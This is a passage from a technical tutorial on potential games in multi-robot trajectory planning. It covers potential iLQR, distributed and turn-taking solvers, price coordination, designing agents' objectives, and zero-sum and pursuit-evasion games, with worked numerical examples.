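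Bhatt and colleagues had two quadcopters carry a half-metre rod through a room while two people walked across it, and the quadcopters turned the rod to get past them. The planner treated each person as a cylinder 2 metres high and about 0.63 metres in radius, and planned half a second ahead. It was given the people's destinations and assumed that they would also make way for the quadcopters. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the method will not work well if people's costs are very different from those the planner assumes.

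### Ending up in the wrong place

The proof that a minimiser of the potential is an equilibrium requires a global minimum, but iLQR finds only local ones. In Huang and colleagues' five-player merging scenario, potential iLQR's solution had a cost 20% higher than IPOPT's on the same problem, so it was not the global minimum.

A variant of the passing example illustrates this. Suppose the agents may pass on either side, so the shortfall is s = 3 − |u1 + u2|, with positive moves to each agent's right. The ground on the left is rough, which doubles the cost of effort there to 2u_i². Suppose first that agent 2 is fixed at u2 = 0. Agent 1 can pass on the right with u1 = 1.5, at a cost of 4.5, or on the left with u1 = −1, at a cost of 6. Both are local minima of the potential. No small change to the left-hand path lowers agent 1's cost, but that path is not an equilibrium, because switching sides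 would lower its cost by 1.5.

If both agents can move, they can pass on the right with u1 = u2 = 1, at a cost of 2 each, or on the left with u1 = u2 = −0.75, at a cost of 3.375 each. This time, passing on the left is a true equilibrium, though a worse one, as keeping left was for the two robots in the corridor. An agent that switched to the right alone would have to make up for the other's move, at a cost of at least 7.03.

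Agents that solve separately have to agree on which side to pass, as well as on the weights. Suppose agent 1 plans to pass on the right and moves by 1, while agent 2 plans to pass on the left and moves by −0.75. Their moves nearly cancel, leaving a shortfall of 2.75, and their costs are about 8.6 and 8.7. The agents will agree if they run identical solvers with the same initial guess and data. Otherwise, they need a convention, such as always keeping to the right.

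The initial guess can also leave a solver stuck between the two sides. Lee gives the example of swinging up a pendulum that hangs straight down. The cost has no slope in either direction, so iLQR starting with zero controls doesn't push the pendulum either way. Two robots driving exactly towards each other have the same problem if the solver starts with zero controls, as potential iLQR does. Bhatt and colleagues observed that PATH sometimes failed to converge on highly symmetrical problems for a similar reason. A small sideways push in the initial guess removes the symmetry.

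All of this assumes that the planner knows the agents' costs. Huang and colleagues ran 500 simulations of an intersection in which a car had to guess the others' intentions. Its closest distance to the others averaged 2.39 metres when it planned only for the most likely intentions, and 2.83 metres when it planned for all the possibilities. Updating the probabilities while driving helped about as much as planning for all the possibilities. With updating, the two averages rose to 2.87 and 2.95 metres.

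### Checking a computed plan

An engineer can test whether a plan is an equilibrium without relying on the theory of potentials. For each agent in turn, the engineer fixes the other agents' controls at their planned values, minimises that agent's cost J_i over its own controls, and records how much J_i falls. The plan passes the test if no agent's cost falls by more than the solver's tolerance.

This takes little computation compared with finding the plan. Each of the N problems contains only one agent's states, so if the agents are alike, one iteration on all N problems takes about 1/N² of the work of one iteration on the joint problem, or 1% with ten agents.

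The test should use J_i rather than P so that it can also reveal whether P was the wrong function. In the downwash example, where the costs split but one agent's thrust moves the other, the test shows that agent 1 can gain 1/9. If the game has constraints, each agent's problem should include only those that apply to that agent. The test would then also catch the case in which only agent 2 is responsible for the clearance, since agent 1 gains 2.25 by not moving.

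The re-optimisation is a local search, so it should start from several guesses, including paths on the other side of each obstacle. With agent 2 parked, a search that starts from agent 1's path on the left finds no gain, but one that starts from a path on the right finds the saving of 1.5. However, the test cannot show that a better equilibrium exists. For example, when both agents move and pass on the left, neither gains from any deviation of its own.

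Zhang and Tsiotras's test is a faster but weaker alternative. It certifies the plan as a local equilibrium if each agent's cost curves upwards in every direction the constraints allow. The solver checks this using the signs of the numbers in a matrix factorisation, without searching for a better plan. In their merging scenario, some runs converged to points that failed the test, especially with many cars. With up to ten random initial guesses, the solver found a certified plan in every trial with two to seven cars and in 98% of trials with eight.

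If a plan fails because the couplings are asymmetric, Kavuncu and colleagues suggest using it as the initial guess for a general game solver, since such solvers are sensitive to the starting point.

### The equilibrium and the social optimum

A plan can pass every one of these tests and still cost the group more than necessary, because the potential counts each coupling once and the sum of the agents' costs counts it twice. In the original passing example, where each agent pays 2 at the equilibrium, the sum is

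J1 + J2 = u1² + u2² + 2s².

Setting its derivatives to zero gives u1 = u2 = 2s, so s = 3 − 4s. Each agent moves by 1.2, the shortfall is 0.6, and each agent's cost is 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8. Both costs are lower than at the equilibrium, but each agent would move less if it could choose for itself. If agent 1 moves by only 0.9, its cost falls from 1.8 to 1.62, and agent 2's rises to 2.25.

The group's cost is 11% higher at the equilibrium than at the optimum. For a general weight b on clearance, the excess is b/(2b + 1)² of the optimal cost, which is at most 12.5%. The excess is small when b is small, because the agents then hardly affect each other, and when b is large, because both plans nearly close the gap.

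The potential is the function to minimise when predicting how independent drivers will behave, or when looking for a plan that nobody has a reason to abandon. An operator who controls every robot in a warehouse and wants the lowest total cost should instead minimise the sum of the robots' costs. This is no harder, because the same solver works with every coupling cost doubled.

An operator can also make the optimum an equilibrium by changing the agents' costs. If each agent's cost in the passing example is u_i² + 2s², the potential becomes u1² + u2² + 2s², which is the original total cost. Each agent's cost then includes the other's shortfall cost as well as its own, much as a congestion charge makes drivers pay for the delay they cause.

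When the agents are coupled only through shared constraints, as in Bhatt and colleagues' test with four robots, the sum of their costs is itself a potential, so no correction is needed.

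## Distributing the computation among the agents

Potential iLQR slows down sharply as robots are added, and the computer that runs it needs every robot's goal and cost weights. Where no such computer exists, each agent has to compute its own part of the solution. For example, Qin and colleagues note that aviation authorities expect several service providers to manage small autonomous aircraft in the same region, so a flight cannot rely on a central authority to keep it clear of other aircraft.

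### A small potential for each neighbourhood

Williams, Chen and Mehr (2023), in *Distributed Potential iLQR*, give each agent a smaller version of the joint problem. At every replanning step, each agent does the following:

1. It takes the trajectories it currently predicts for everyone and links any two agents that come within a threshold distance of each other at some point in the horizon. The threshold is the distance at which the coupling cost begins, multiplied by a chosen factor of at least 1.
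2. It writes down a local potential for itself and the agents linked to it, its neighbours.
3. It minimises this local potential with potential iLQR, which gives a plan for itself and one for each neighbour.
4. It carries out only its own control.
5. It sends its solution to the others, who use it to draw the next graph of links.

The difficulty is in the second step. The paper illustrates the graph with five agents, in which the linked pairs are 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4 and 4–5. With K_i for tracking costs and C_ij for coupling costs, the local potential that the paper suggests for agent 1 is

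K_1 + K_2 + K_3 + C_12 + C_13.

Agent 1's calculation omits C_23, which is part of the full potential, so agents 2 and 3 may drive through each other in that calculation even though they avoid each other in reality. Agent 1 also omits K_4, K_5, C_24 and C_45, although agent 2's need to avoid agent 4 affects how much room agent 2 leaves for agent 1.

Suppose every linked pair needs a combined clearance of 3, as in the passing example. Agent i's cost is u_i², plus (3 − u_i − u_j)² for each neighbour j. The table compares the equilibrium moves with those the agents make when each minimises its own local potential. In the last column, each local potential also includes the couplings between the agent's neighbours, such as C_23 for agent 1.

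| Agent | Neighbours | Equilibrium | Local potential as published | With couplings between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 1.35 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 1.26 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the published form, every agent moves too far. Agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will move by 0.75, because its calculation includes no other agent for agent 2 to avoid, but agent 2 moves by 1.8. Agent 1's cost is then 2.34, which it could reduce to 1.26 by moving only 0.9, so the plans do not form an equilibrium. The error could be more dangerous in other layouts, for example if a neighbour swerves towards agent 1 to avoid a robot that agent 1 left out of its calculation.

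Including the couplings between neighbours removes most of the error for agents 1 and 3. It does not reduce the error for agents 4 and 5, whose neighbours are not linked to each other, so their error comes entirely from couplings further away. A larger threshold would include those couplings, and once every agent is linked to every other, the corrected local potential equals the full potential. With three or more agents, the published form does not equal the full potential at any threshold. For example, three fully linked agents would still each move by 1.5 instead of 1.2.

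Communication does not correct the mistake either, because the agents use each other's plans only to decide which agents are linked. If they repeated the calculation from the same state with the same links, they would get the same moves. Replanning from a new state helps, since each agent then sees where the others have actually gone.

### What the tests measured

Williams and colleagues ran both the centralised and the distributed planner from 30 random starting conditions, with three models of the dynamics: a point mass moving in a plane, a unicycle and a quadcopter with six state variables. The horizon was 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the coupling cost began at a distance of 0.5 metres. With no limit on computing time, the distributed planner was consistently faster. The margin grew with the number of agents and was largest for the point mass.

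They then stopped both solvers after a fixed time, as a real robot would have to, and measured how far the agents still were from their goals. With more than six agents, the centralised planner's results became much more variable, while the distributed planner stayed consistent and got closer to the goals in most cases. This is good evidence that getting a rough answer on time is better than waiting for a precise one. But distance to the goal does not show whether any agent could have lowered its own cost by deviating, so the tests give little information about how close the plans were to an equilibrium.

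In a hardware experiment, five small quadcopters flew around one another at two separate intersections. A single laptop did all the computing, so the experiment did not test the effects of late or lost messages between the quadcopters.

Williams and colleagues leave open how the local problems affect one another, whether the method has any guarantee, and how far its plans are from the optimum. They also found that the consistency of the trajectories depends on the cost weights, and suggest looking for a way to tune them automatically. Huang and colleagues object that the method is prone to suboptimal plans and cannot plan far ahead, because an agent's neighbours may change along the way.

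### Taking turns

Having the agents plan one at a time has a firmer basis. Each agent minimises its own cost while the others keep their current plans, as in the table of alternating moves for the passing example, so the potential never rises. This holds even if an agent stops its solver early, provided it adopts the new plan only when that plan lowers its cost.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, use this method to model drivers at intersections without traffic lights. A neural network infers each driver's weight on safety from recorded traffic, and the game has a weighted potential. They prove that if each driver's best reply is always unique, any point that the plans keep returning to is a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires each driver to find the global minimum of its own problem, but it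 does not require convexity. Uniqueness can also fail in ordinary situations. For example, a robot that meets another exactly head-on may do equally well by passing on the left or the right.

For weighted potential games in which each agent's cost is strongly convex in its own move, *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning* (2024) proves a more precise result. Each reply improves the potential by at least a constant times the square of the change in the agent's move. The paper uses this to show that the changes must shrink to zero. In the passing example the constant is 2, so agent 1's first move of 1.5 lowers P by 2 × 1.5² = 4.5.

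Each agent needs only its neighbours' current plans, not their goals or tracking costs, because it no longer has to plan for them. Agents that are not linked can move at the same time, since neither affects the other's cost. In the five-agent graph, agents 1 and 4 can go first, then 2 and 5, then 3. If they start from the moves that the published local potentials produced, one such round lowers the full potential from 11.51 to 8.97, compared with a minimum of 8.71. An engineer could therefore use distributed potential iLQR for a first guess and use any remaining time for rounds of best replies.

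Linked agents, however, should not move at the same time. Suppose three agents share a single shortfall, s = 3 − u1 − u2 − u3, and each minimizes u_i² + s². If all start at 0, each agent's best reply is 1.5. If all three move to 1.5, they overshoot, and each agent's best reply is then 0. They will alternate between 0 and 1.5 forever, although the game has an exact potential and taking turns would bring them to the equilibrium at 0.75. In *Coordinated Car-following Using Distributed MPC* (2025), all the cars reply simultaneously to one another's plans from the previous round, and after a fixed number of rounds each carries out the first action of its plan. The cars do not have to wait for one another, but without further conditions the potential may rise from one round to the next.

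Agents that take turns can also stop before they reach the minimum of the potential. If 4·|s| replaces the squared shortfall in the passing example, agent i's cost is u_i² + 4·|3 − u1 − u2|. Agent 1 moves first and goes to 2, since moving further would raise its cost. Agent 2 closes the remaining gap by moving 1. Neither can then lower its cost by changing its move alone, so they stop at (2, 1), where the potential is 5. Its minimum is 4.5, at (1.5, 1.5). The potential is convex, but it has a kink where the shortfall is zero, and the agents would have to move along the kink together to reach the minimum. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) gives a similar example, in which agents stop at (4, −4) although the optimum is (0, 0). It also proves that, for its class of games, best replies reach the optimum if the shared term is differentiable.

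A hard constraint has the same effect as a kink. If the agents must keep a clearance of at least 3 and agent 1 plans first, agent 1 has to move by 3, and agent 2 then has no reason to move. The result is an equilibrium, but which agent moves depends on the order of planning.

*Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) applies the finite improvement property to air traffic. The game has a potential for one value of a parameter in its costs. For the other values, it has one only while the set of overloaded sectors stays the same, so the scheme forbids changes that would overload another sector. The process then still ends after finitely many changes. *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) describes a version of this process in which agents ignore small gains, which works even when the game has only an approximate potential.

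The number of turns can still be large. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that gradient descent works for potential games, but computing an equilibrium to exponentially small precision is probably hard. In receding horizon control, agents may have to stop after a few rounds, so results about exact equilibria no longer apply. For example, *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (2026) proves convergence for agents coupled only through shared constraints. The proof shows that the potential falls at every replanning step, but it assumes that the agents reach the equilibrium each time.

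### Agreeing on a price

The agents can agree on a price for their interaction instead of sharing plans. In the passing example, minimising the potential means choosing u1, u2 and s to minimise u1² + u2² + s², subject to u1 + u2 + s = 3. Suppose each agent is paid y for every unit of clearance it provides. It then minimises u_i² − y·u_i, which gives u_i = y/2, and the same calculation for the shortfall gives s = y/2. The three add up to 3 when y = 2, so each agent moves by 1, as in the equilibrium. Once the agents know the price, neither needs to know the other's costs.

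The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is a standard way to find such prices. In Huang and colleagues' version, each agent keeps its own estimate of the price for every coupling it takes part in. It uses these estimates to solve its own planning problem, sends each one to the other agent in that coupling, and adjusts it until the two agents' estimates agree. The agents can do this in parallel.

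Their convergence theorem requires convex costs and constraints, and robot navigation has neither. Huang and colleagues therefore linearise the dynamics around the current trajectories and replace the collision costs with convex quadratic ones. They run at most three rounds of ADMM on this approximation, update the trajectories with a line search as in iLQR, and approximate again. The theorem applies to each convex approximation but not to the whole procedure, and three rounds usually don't solve even the approximation exactly. The agents must also exchange trajectories before each new approximation, because the gradient of a collision cost depends on both agents' positions.

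Even so, the results are good. Huang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier decentralised iLQR on the problems described above, in which each possible intention of a driver counts as a player:

| Method | Intersection, 25 players: time, final cost | Merging, 13 players: time, final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier decentralised iLQR | 2.55 s, 967.8 | 0.63 s, 835.8 |
| Their method, one process | 1.65 s, 939.6 | 1.00 s, 655.9 |
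| Their method, one process per player | 0.18 s, 939.6 | 0.23 s, 655.9 |

Both versions of their method were also faster than centralised potential iLQR on these problems and ended with lower costs. When the number of players at the intersection rose from 5 to 25, their parallel version took only 3.3 times as long. However, all the processes ran on one server, so the times do not include delays from sending messages between vehicles. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with distributed potential iLQR.

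If speed is the only reason to split the problem, a faster joint solver may work as well. Zhang and colleagues solve the whole problem jointly and save time by reusing one matrix factorisation. They report large speed gains for eight racing cars and for six vehicles merging from a ramp.

### Choosing the agents' objectives

In all of these methods, the agents' costs are given. An engineer who builds the whole team can instead start from the team's goal and choose costs for the agents that make this goal the potential. According to Li and Marden, in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, a 2011 conference paper, the main advantage is that the engineer can design the game first and then separately pick any learning rule known to work for potential games.

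The best-known recipe is to charge each agent its marginal contribution, which is the team's cost minus what the team's cost would be if that agent did nothing. The second term does not depend on what the agent does, so the team's cost is an exact potential. In the passing example, the team's cost is u1² + u2² + 2s². If agent 1 did nothing, it would be u2² + 2(3 − u2)², so agent 1's charge is

u1² + 2s² − 2(3 − u2)².

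This is the cost that made the social optimum an equilibrium in the discussion of potential iLQR, except for the last term, which agent 1 cannot influence. At that optimum, both agents move by 1.2 and agent 1's charge is −4.32, meaning that its presence lowers the team's total cost by 4.32.

Gürdal Arslan, Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma used this idea in 2007 to assign vehicles to targets, with rewards instead of costs. Agents that follow such rewards can still settle on an assignment that isn't the best one. Suppose robot 1 can inspect site A, which is worth 10, or site B, which is worth 9, and robot 2 can inspect site A or site C, which is worth 1. Inspecting a site twice adds nothing, and each robot's reward is the value that the team would lose without it. The best assignment sends robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A, for a total of 19. But if robot 1 is at A and robot 2 is at C, the total is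 11 and neither robot will move, because robot 1 would receive 9 instead of 10 at B, and robot 2 would receive nothing at A while robot 1 is there.

### Escaping from poor equilibria

Log-linear learning lets agents leave such an equilibrium by sometimes making a worse choice. At each step, one randomly selected agent reconsiders its action and chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(θ·reward), where the reward is calculated with the other agents' current actions held fixed. The parameter θ measures the agent's rationality. When θ = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and when θ is large it almost always chooses the best option.

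In a potential game with finitely many actions, the share of time the agents then spend in each joint action is proportional to exp(θΦ), where Φ is the potential, here the total value of the inspected sites. With θ = 0.1 the two robots spend about 44% of their time in the best assignment, and with θ = 1 more than 99.9%. A higher θ also makes them slower to escape the poor assignment, where a robot that reconsiders takes the worse option about 27% of the time with θ = 1 but only about once in 22,000 times with θ = 10. The engineer has to balance time spent in the best assignment against speed of escape. The method suits slow decisions, such as assigning tasks, better than fast ones, such as steering.

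To use such a rule, an agent must compute its reward. In the inspection problem, a robot needs to know only about the others that can reach the same sites. But if the team's objective depends on everyone's actions at once, so does each agent's marginal contribution, and the agent needs information from the whole team. Li and Marden note that the same is true of rewards based on the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could form. Both rules guarantee that a potential exists, but neither guarantees that agents need only local information or that equilibria are good for the team. Li and Marden say that achieving both properties within potential games is impossible in many cases.

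They get around this by adding a state to the game. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's decision and passes parts of its estimates to its neighbours so that the average estimate of each decision always equals the true decision. An agent's cost combines the team's objective, evaluated at its own and its neighbours' estimates, with a penalty for disagreeing with its neighbours. At an equilibrium all the estimates agree, so they are correct, and the decisions minimise the team's objective.

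The result requires a convex, differentiable objective and a connected network. The network must also meet at least one of three conditions: it has an odd number of agents, two agents have different numbers of neighbours, or the agents cannot be divided into two groups with links only between the groups. A network of just two agents, as in the passing example, meets none of them. The method also requires more memory and communication as the network grows, since with 100 agents each has to maintain 100 estimates.

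### When no choice of reward gives a potential

This approach does not work at all for some tasks. *Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) studies vehicles that each announce a priority level at an intersection. Vehicles with higher levels go first, and a fixed rule breaks ties. In the basic version, a vehicle loses one point for every conflicting vehicle that goes before it.

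Two vehicles and two levels are enough to rule out a potential. Suppose vehicle 1 wins ties and both vehicles start at the low level. Vehicle 2 raises its level and gains 1 because it now goes first. Vehicle 1 then raises its level and gains 1 because it wins the tie. Vehicle 2 returns to the low level and loses nothing because it was already second. Vehicle 1 also returns to the low level and loses nothing because it still goes first. Both vehicles are back where they started, but their gains add up to 2 instead of 0, so the game fails the loop test.

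Lin and colleagues measure how well a common objective can approximate these incentives by summing the squared differences between the change in the moving vehicle's payoff and the change in the common objective, over all possible moves by a single vehicle. In the two-vehicle game, the best common objective rises by 1/2 whenever a vehicle raises its level. The vehicle's payoff actually rises by 1 for two of the four possible raises and by 0 for the other two, so the approximation is off by 1/2 every time. The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared gains to 2, so the relative error, which is the ratio of these sums, is 1/2. For larger intersections, the relative error is at least 1/(d + 1), where d is the largest number of conflicts that any one vehicle has. With eight vehicles that each conflict with four others, it is exactly 1/5.

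Lin and colleagues prove that changing how a vehicle's payoff depends on its position, for example by adding a bonus for going first, cannot remove the error when all N vehicles conflict with one another, there are at least three levels and a fixed ranking of the vehicles breaks ties. Every non-constant payoff that depends only on position leaves a relative error of at least 1/N, and only payoffs that change by the same amount with each position achieve this minimum. This is because exactly one vehicle in each pair goes first, so whatever one gains in priority the other loses.

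Charging for high priority does not help either. In the basic version, it does not change the squared error, and even a tiny charge per level eliminates every equilibrium without randomisation. In the two-vehicle game, if both vehicles are at the high level, vehicle 2 lowers its level to save the charge, because it will go second anyway. Vehicle 1 can then lower its own level and still go first. Vehicle 2 then gains by raising its level again, vehicle 1 follows, and the cycle repeats. Payments between the vehicles can remove the error in the basic version, but they have to depend on the levels of both vehicles in each pair.

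Without a charge, agents who take turns still reach an equilibrium even though the game has no potential. A vehicle can gain only by raising its level, so eight vehicles with three levels can make at most 16 strictly improving moves. If the tie-breaking rule ranks all the vehicles, every equilibrium also produces the same order of service, because the vehicles in effect raise their levels until that rule decides the order.

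Log-linear learning is more sensitive, because it depends on the size of the gains as well as their sign. When θ is small, the share of time in each joint action is still close to the formula for potential games, but the vehicles also circulate through loops like the one above. Raising the rationality θ does not fully prevent this. In the eight-vehicle intersection with three levels, the vehicles spent only about 65% of their time at an equilibrium even with θ = 8. A vehicle that would keep its place in the order at a lower level gains nothing from the higher one, and when it drops down it can let another vehicle overtake.

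## Opposed interests: what a zero-sum component does to the potential

The vehicles at the intersection had opposed interests in who goes first. In a two-agent zero-sum game, J2 = −J1, so any change that lowers one agent's cost raises the other's by the same amount. Such a game has an exact or weighted potential only if neither agent's choice affects which choice is best for the other.

### Why two opponents rarely share a potential

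Let Z(a, v) be agent 1's cost when it plays a and agent 2 plays v, so that agent 2's cost is −Z(a, v). Suppose the game has a weighted potential P with weights w1 and w2. Take the four-step loop that starts at (a, v), with agent 1 switching first to a′ and agent 2 then to v′, and define

D = Z(a, v) − Z(a′, v) − Z(a, v′) + Z(a′, v′).

Each agent's two moves change its own cost by −D in total. (If the agents had identical costs, the totals would be −D for agent 1 and +D for agent 2, which cancel.) Around the loop, P therefore changes by −D/w1 − D/w2. This change must be zero because P returns to its starting value, and both weights are positive, so D = 0.

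Now hold a′ and v′ fixed and rearrange D = 0:

Z(a, v) = Z(a, v′) + [Z(a′, v) − Z(a′, v′)].

The first term depends only on agent 1's strategy and the bracket only on agent 2's. The costs are therefore J1 = f(u1) + g(u2) and J2 = −f(u1) − g(u2). Conversely, every game of this form has the exact potential f(u1) − g(u2). Agent 1 minimises f and agent 2 maximises g, and neither needs to know the other's strategy. The argument holds for any kind of strategy, including open-loop plans and feedback rules.

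In a contest over relative progress alone, each player's cost separates into one term for each player. Suppose two cars drive on separate tracks and cover distances x1 and x2. Each car's cost is the other's lead, so J1 = x2 − x1 and J2 = x1 − x2. The game is zero-sum, but −x1 − x2 is an exact potential, and each car drives as far as it can. Candogan and colleagues give a version with two options per player as an example of a zero-sum potential game. If the cars share a track and one can block the other, the costs no longer separate, and racing planners have to deal with this difficulty.

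### Three agents and weaker potentials

The proof fails with three agents, because a third agent can absorb the difference. Let φ12 be any function of the strategies of agents 1 and 2, and define φ13 and φ23 in the same way. Give the agents these payoffs:

- Agent 1: φ12 + φ13 − 2φ23
- Agent 2: φ12 + φ23 − 2φ13
- Agent 3: φ13 + φ23 − 2φ12

They add up to zero, and φ12 + φ13 + φ23 is an exact potential because no agent can affect its own last term. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) shows that every three-player game that is both a potential game and equivalent to a zero-sum game takes this form. Two games are equivalent here if each player's payoffs in them differ only by an amount that the player's own choice does not affect.

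The same formula works for costs, so three robots that avoid each other, with symmetric proximity costs, are playing a game equivalent to a zero-sum one. In the earlier example with a 2.4-metre threshold, the proximity costs were 0.16 for agents 1 and 2, 0.04 for agents 1 and 3, and zero for agents 2 and 3. Subtracting twice the cost of the pair that excludes each agent from that agent's total cost gives 0.20, 0.08 and −0.28, which add up to zero. This doesn't change any robot's incentives, because a robot cannot affect the cost of a pair it is not in. *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) points out that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a fictitious player. With more than two agents, then, knowing that a game is zero-sum tells us little about whether their interests conflict.

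The proof also leaves room for an ordinal potential, which has to match only the signs of the cost changes. Take a zero-sum game in which agent 1 picks the row, agent 2 picks the column, and agent 1's cost is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.5 |

Here D = 1.5, so the game has no exact or weighted potential. Agent 1 prefers the bottom row in either column. Agent 2, which wants agent 1's cost to be high, prefers left if agent 1 is at the top and right if agent 1 is at the bottom. The game does have an ordinal potential, with values 3 at top right, 2 at top left, 1 at bottom left and 0 at bottom right, because every improving move lowers the value. The minimum, at bottom right, is the equilibrium. Agent 2's best choice still depends on agent 1's, which an exact potential would not have allowed.

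Matching pennies has no potential of any of these kinds. Each agent shows heads or tails. Agent 1's cost is −1 if the coins match and 1 if they differ, and agent 2's is the reverse. Suppose both start at heads and take turns switching. If agent 1 goes first, each switch raises the mover's cost by 2, so the sum around the four-step loop is 8 instead of 0. If agent 2 goes first, each switch lowers the mover's cost by 2, so agents that keep improving will cycle forever. The only equilibrium is for each agent to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

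### The passing example as a pursuit

To turn the passing example into a pursuit, read s = 3 − u1 − u2 as the distance between a pursuer, agent 1, and an evader, agent 2. Set b = 1/2 and reverse the sign of the coupling for agent 2:

J1 = u1² + s²/2 and J2 = u2² − s²/2.

The agents have exactly opposite interests in the distance, but the game isn't zero-sum because their costs add up to u1² + u2². The cross-derivatives are 1 for J1 and −1 for J2. Since their signs differ, no positive rescaling can make them equal, so the game has neither an exact nor a weighted potential.

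The game does have an equilibrium. Agent 1's optimality condition is u1 = s/2 and agent 2's is u2 = −s/2. Agent 1 moves toward agent 2, and agent 2 moves away by the same amount, so the distance s stays at 3 and the equilibrium is (u1, u2) = (1.5, −1.5). Agent 1's cost is 6.75 and agent 2's is −2.25.

The distance drops out of the summed costs, so minimising them gives (0, 0), where both agents stand still. This plan has a lower total cost than the equilibrium, but neither agent would stick to it. If the other stayed still, agent 1 could reduce its cost from 4.5 to 3 by moving 1 towards agent 2, and agent 2 could reduce its cost from −4.5 to −9 by moving 3 away.

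The value of b matters more here than in the original example. The optimality conditions give (3b, −3b) for a general b, but if b is greater than 1, the benefit of distance grows faster than the evader's cost of effort. The evader can then always do better by running further, so the game has no equilibrium.

### One function, minimised by one agent and maximised by the other

A single function can still describe the pursuit. Define

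L = u1² − u2² + s²/2.

L equals J1 minus u2², and agent 1 cannot influence u2², so agent 1 minimises J1 by minimising L. L also equals u1² minus J2, and agent 2 cannot influence u1², so agent 2 minimises J2 by maximising L. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of L, with a minimum in u1 and a maximum in u2.

In terms of the earlier rescaling condition, β_i·c_ij = β_j·c_ji, L is a weighted potential in which the evader has a negative β. Unequal weights on the distance change only the size of the β's. The idea also extends to teams. If two pursuers avoid colliding with each other while chasing one evader, both pursuers have a positive β and the evader has a negative one. But no saddle function of this kind exists if agent 1 chases agent 2, agent 2 chases agent 3 and agent 3 chases agent 1, because each chase requires the two agents' β's to have opposite signs, and this is impossible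 for all three pairs at once.

Potential iLQR cannot solve a saddle problem, because minimising L over both agents' moves would send the evader towards agent 1 and beyond it without limit. A min-max solver can build the same quadratic model, check that it curves upwards in the pursuer's controls and downwards in the evader's, and then solve for the point where its slope is zero in all directions. In this example, both slopes of L are −3 at (0, 0), and its matrix of second derivatives has rows (3, 1) and (1, −1), so a single step leads to (1.5, −1.5).

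Two of the safeguards for iLQR have to change. Adding a large enough positive μ to the whole diagonal would turn the evader's maximum into a minimum, so the solver should add μ to the pursuer's diagonal entries and subtract it from the evader's. The line search also cannot accept or reject steps by whether L falls, since a good step may raise or lower it.

A better measure of progress is the total amount that the agents could gain by deviating, each on its own. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use this function to study zero-sum games and their equivalents. In the pursuit it is

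Φ = [u1² + (3 − u1)²] + [u2² − (3 − u2)²/3].

At (0, 0), Φ is 6, the sum of agent 1's possible gain of 1.5 and agent 2's of 4.5. Its minimum is 0, at the equilibrium. The first bracket is agent 1's worst case, the highest value L can take for a given u1, so agent 1 can find its move by minimising that bracket alone. However, evaluating Φ normally takes one trajectory optimisation per agent, as in the earlier check of a computed plan. Hwang and Rey-Bellet give conditions under which Φ is strictly convex and the game therefore has at most one equilibrium. The pursuit satisfies these conditions. They also use Φ to prove that a contest has a unique equilibrium if the players share a fixed prize in proportion to their efforts and pay a constant price per unit of effort.

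### Pursuit-evasion and H-infinity control

Control theorists have studied saddle problems since at least the 1950s, when Rufus Isaacs developed much of the theory of differential games by studying pursuit and evasion. In these games, the pursuer minimises a single objective, such as the time until capture, and the evader maximises it.

In H-infinity control, the opponent is imaginary. The engineer wants a controller that works under any disturbance, so the design treats the disturbance as an adversary that pays for its own effort. Suppose agent 2 in the pursuit is a gust of wind. Since (1.5, −1.5) is a saddle point where L = 4.5, a controller that chooses u1 = 1.5 has the guarantee

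u1² + s²/2 ≤ 4.5 + u2²

for every gust u2. A controller that expects no wind would choose u1 = 1. Its cost in still air is 3 instead of 3.375, but the best constant it can guarantee in place of 4.5 is 5. The engineer can strengthen the guarantee by charging the adversary less for its effort, up to a point. If the charge falls below u2²/2, the adversary gains without limit from stronger gusts and no guarantee is possible. (The adversary that Qin and colleagues used for aircraft had a fixed budget instead of a charge, which avoids this problem.)

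With real opponents, the saddle function, like a potential, may be valid for open-loop plans but not for feedback policies. Consider a game in which the pursuer and evader each take two steps and the cost of distance applies only at the end. In the open-loop equilibrium, the pursuer moves 1.5 and the evader −1.5 in each step, and their costs are 9 and 0. In the feedback equilibrium, they first move 1.5 and −0.5, then 1 and −1. The final distance falls to 2 and the costs to 5.25 and −0.75, so both agents are better off. The evader runs less at first because a larger distance would make the pursuer run harder in the next step.

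The saddle point of L does not give this result, even with feedback. If the agents' costs were exactly L and −L, the feedback and open-loop equilibria would have the same moves, 1.5 and −1.5 in both steps. The pursuer benefits from tiring the evader under L but not under J1.

### Splitting a game into parts

Most interactions mix common and opposed interests, and there are several ways to separate them. The simplest one for two agents is to write

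J1 = C + Z and J2 = C − Z,

where C = (J1 + J2)/2 is a common-interest part and Z = (J1 − J2)/2 is a zero-sum part. But C is not a reliable guide to the potential. In the original passing example, with b = 1 for both agents, C is half the total cost, so minimising it gives the social optimum instead of the equilibrium.

Candogan and colleagues give an even starker case, in which each of two players receives 1 for its first option and −1 for its second, whatever the other does. The players do not interact, yet the zero-sum part of this game is the contest over relative progress. A game can therefore have a zero-sum part even when its players make separate decisions and have no conflict.

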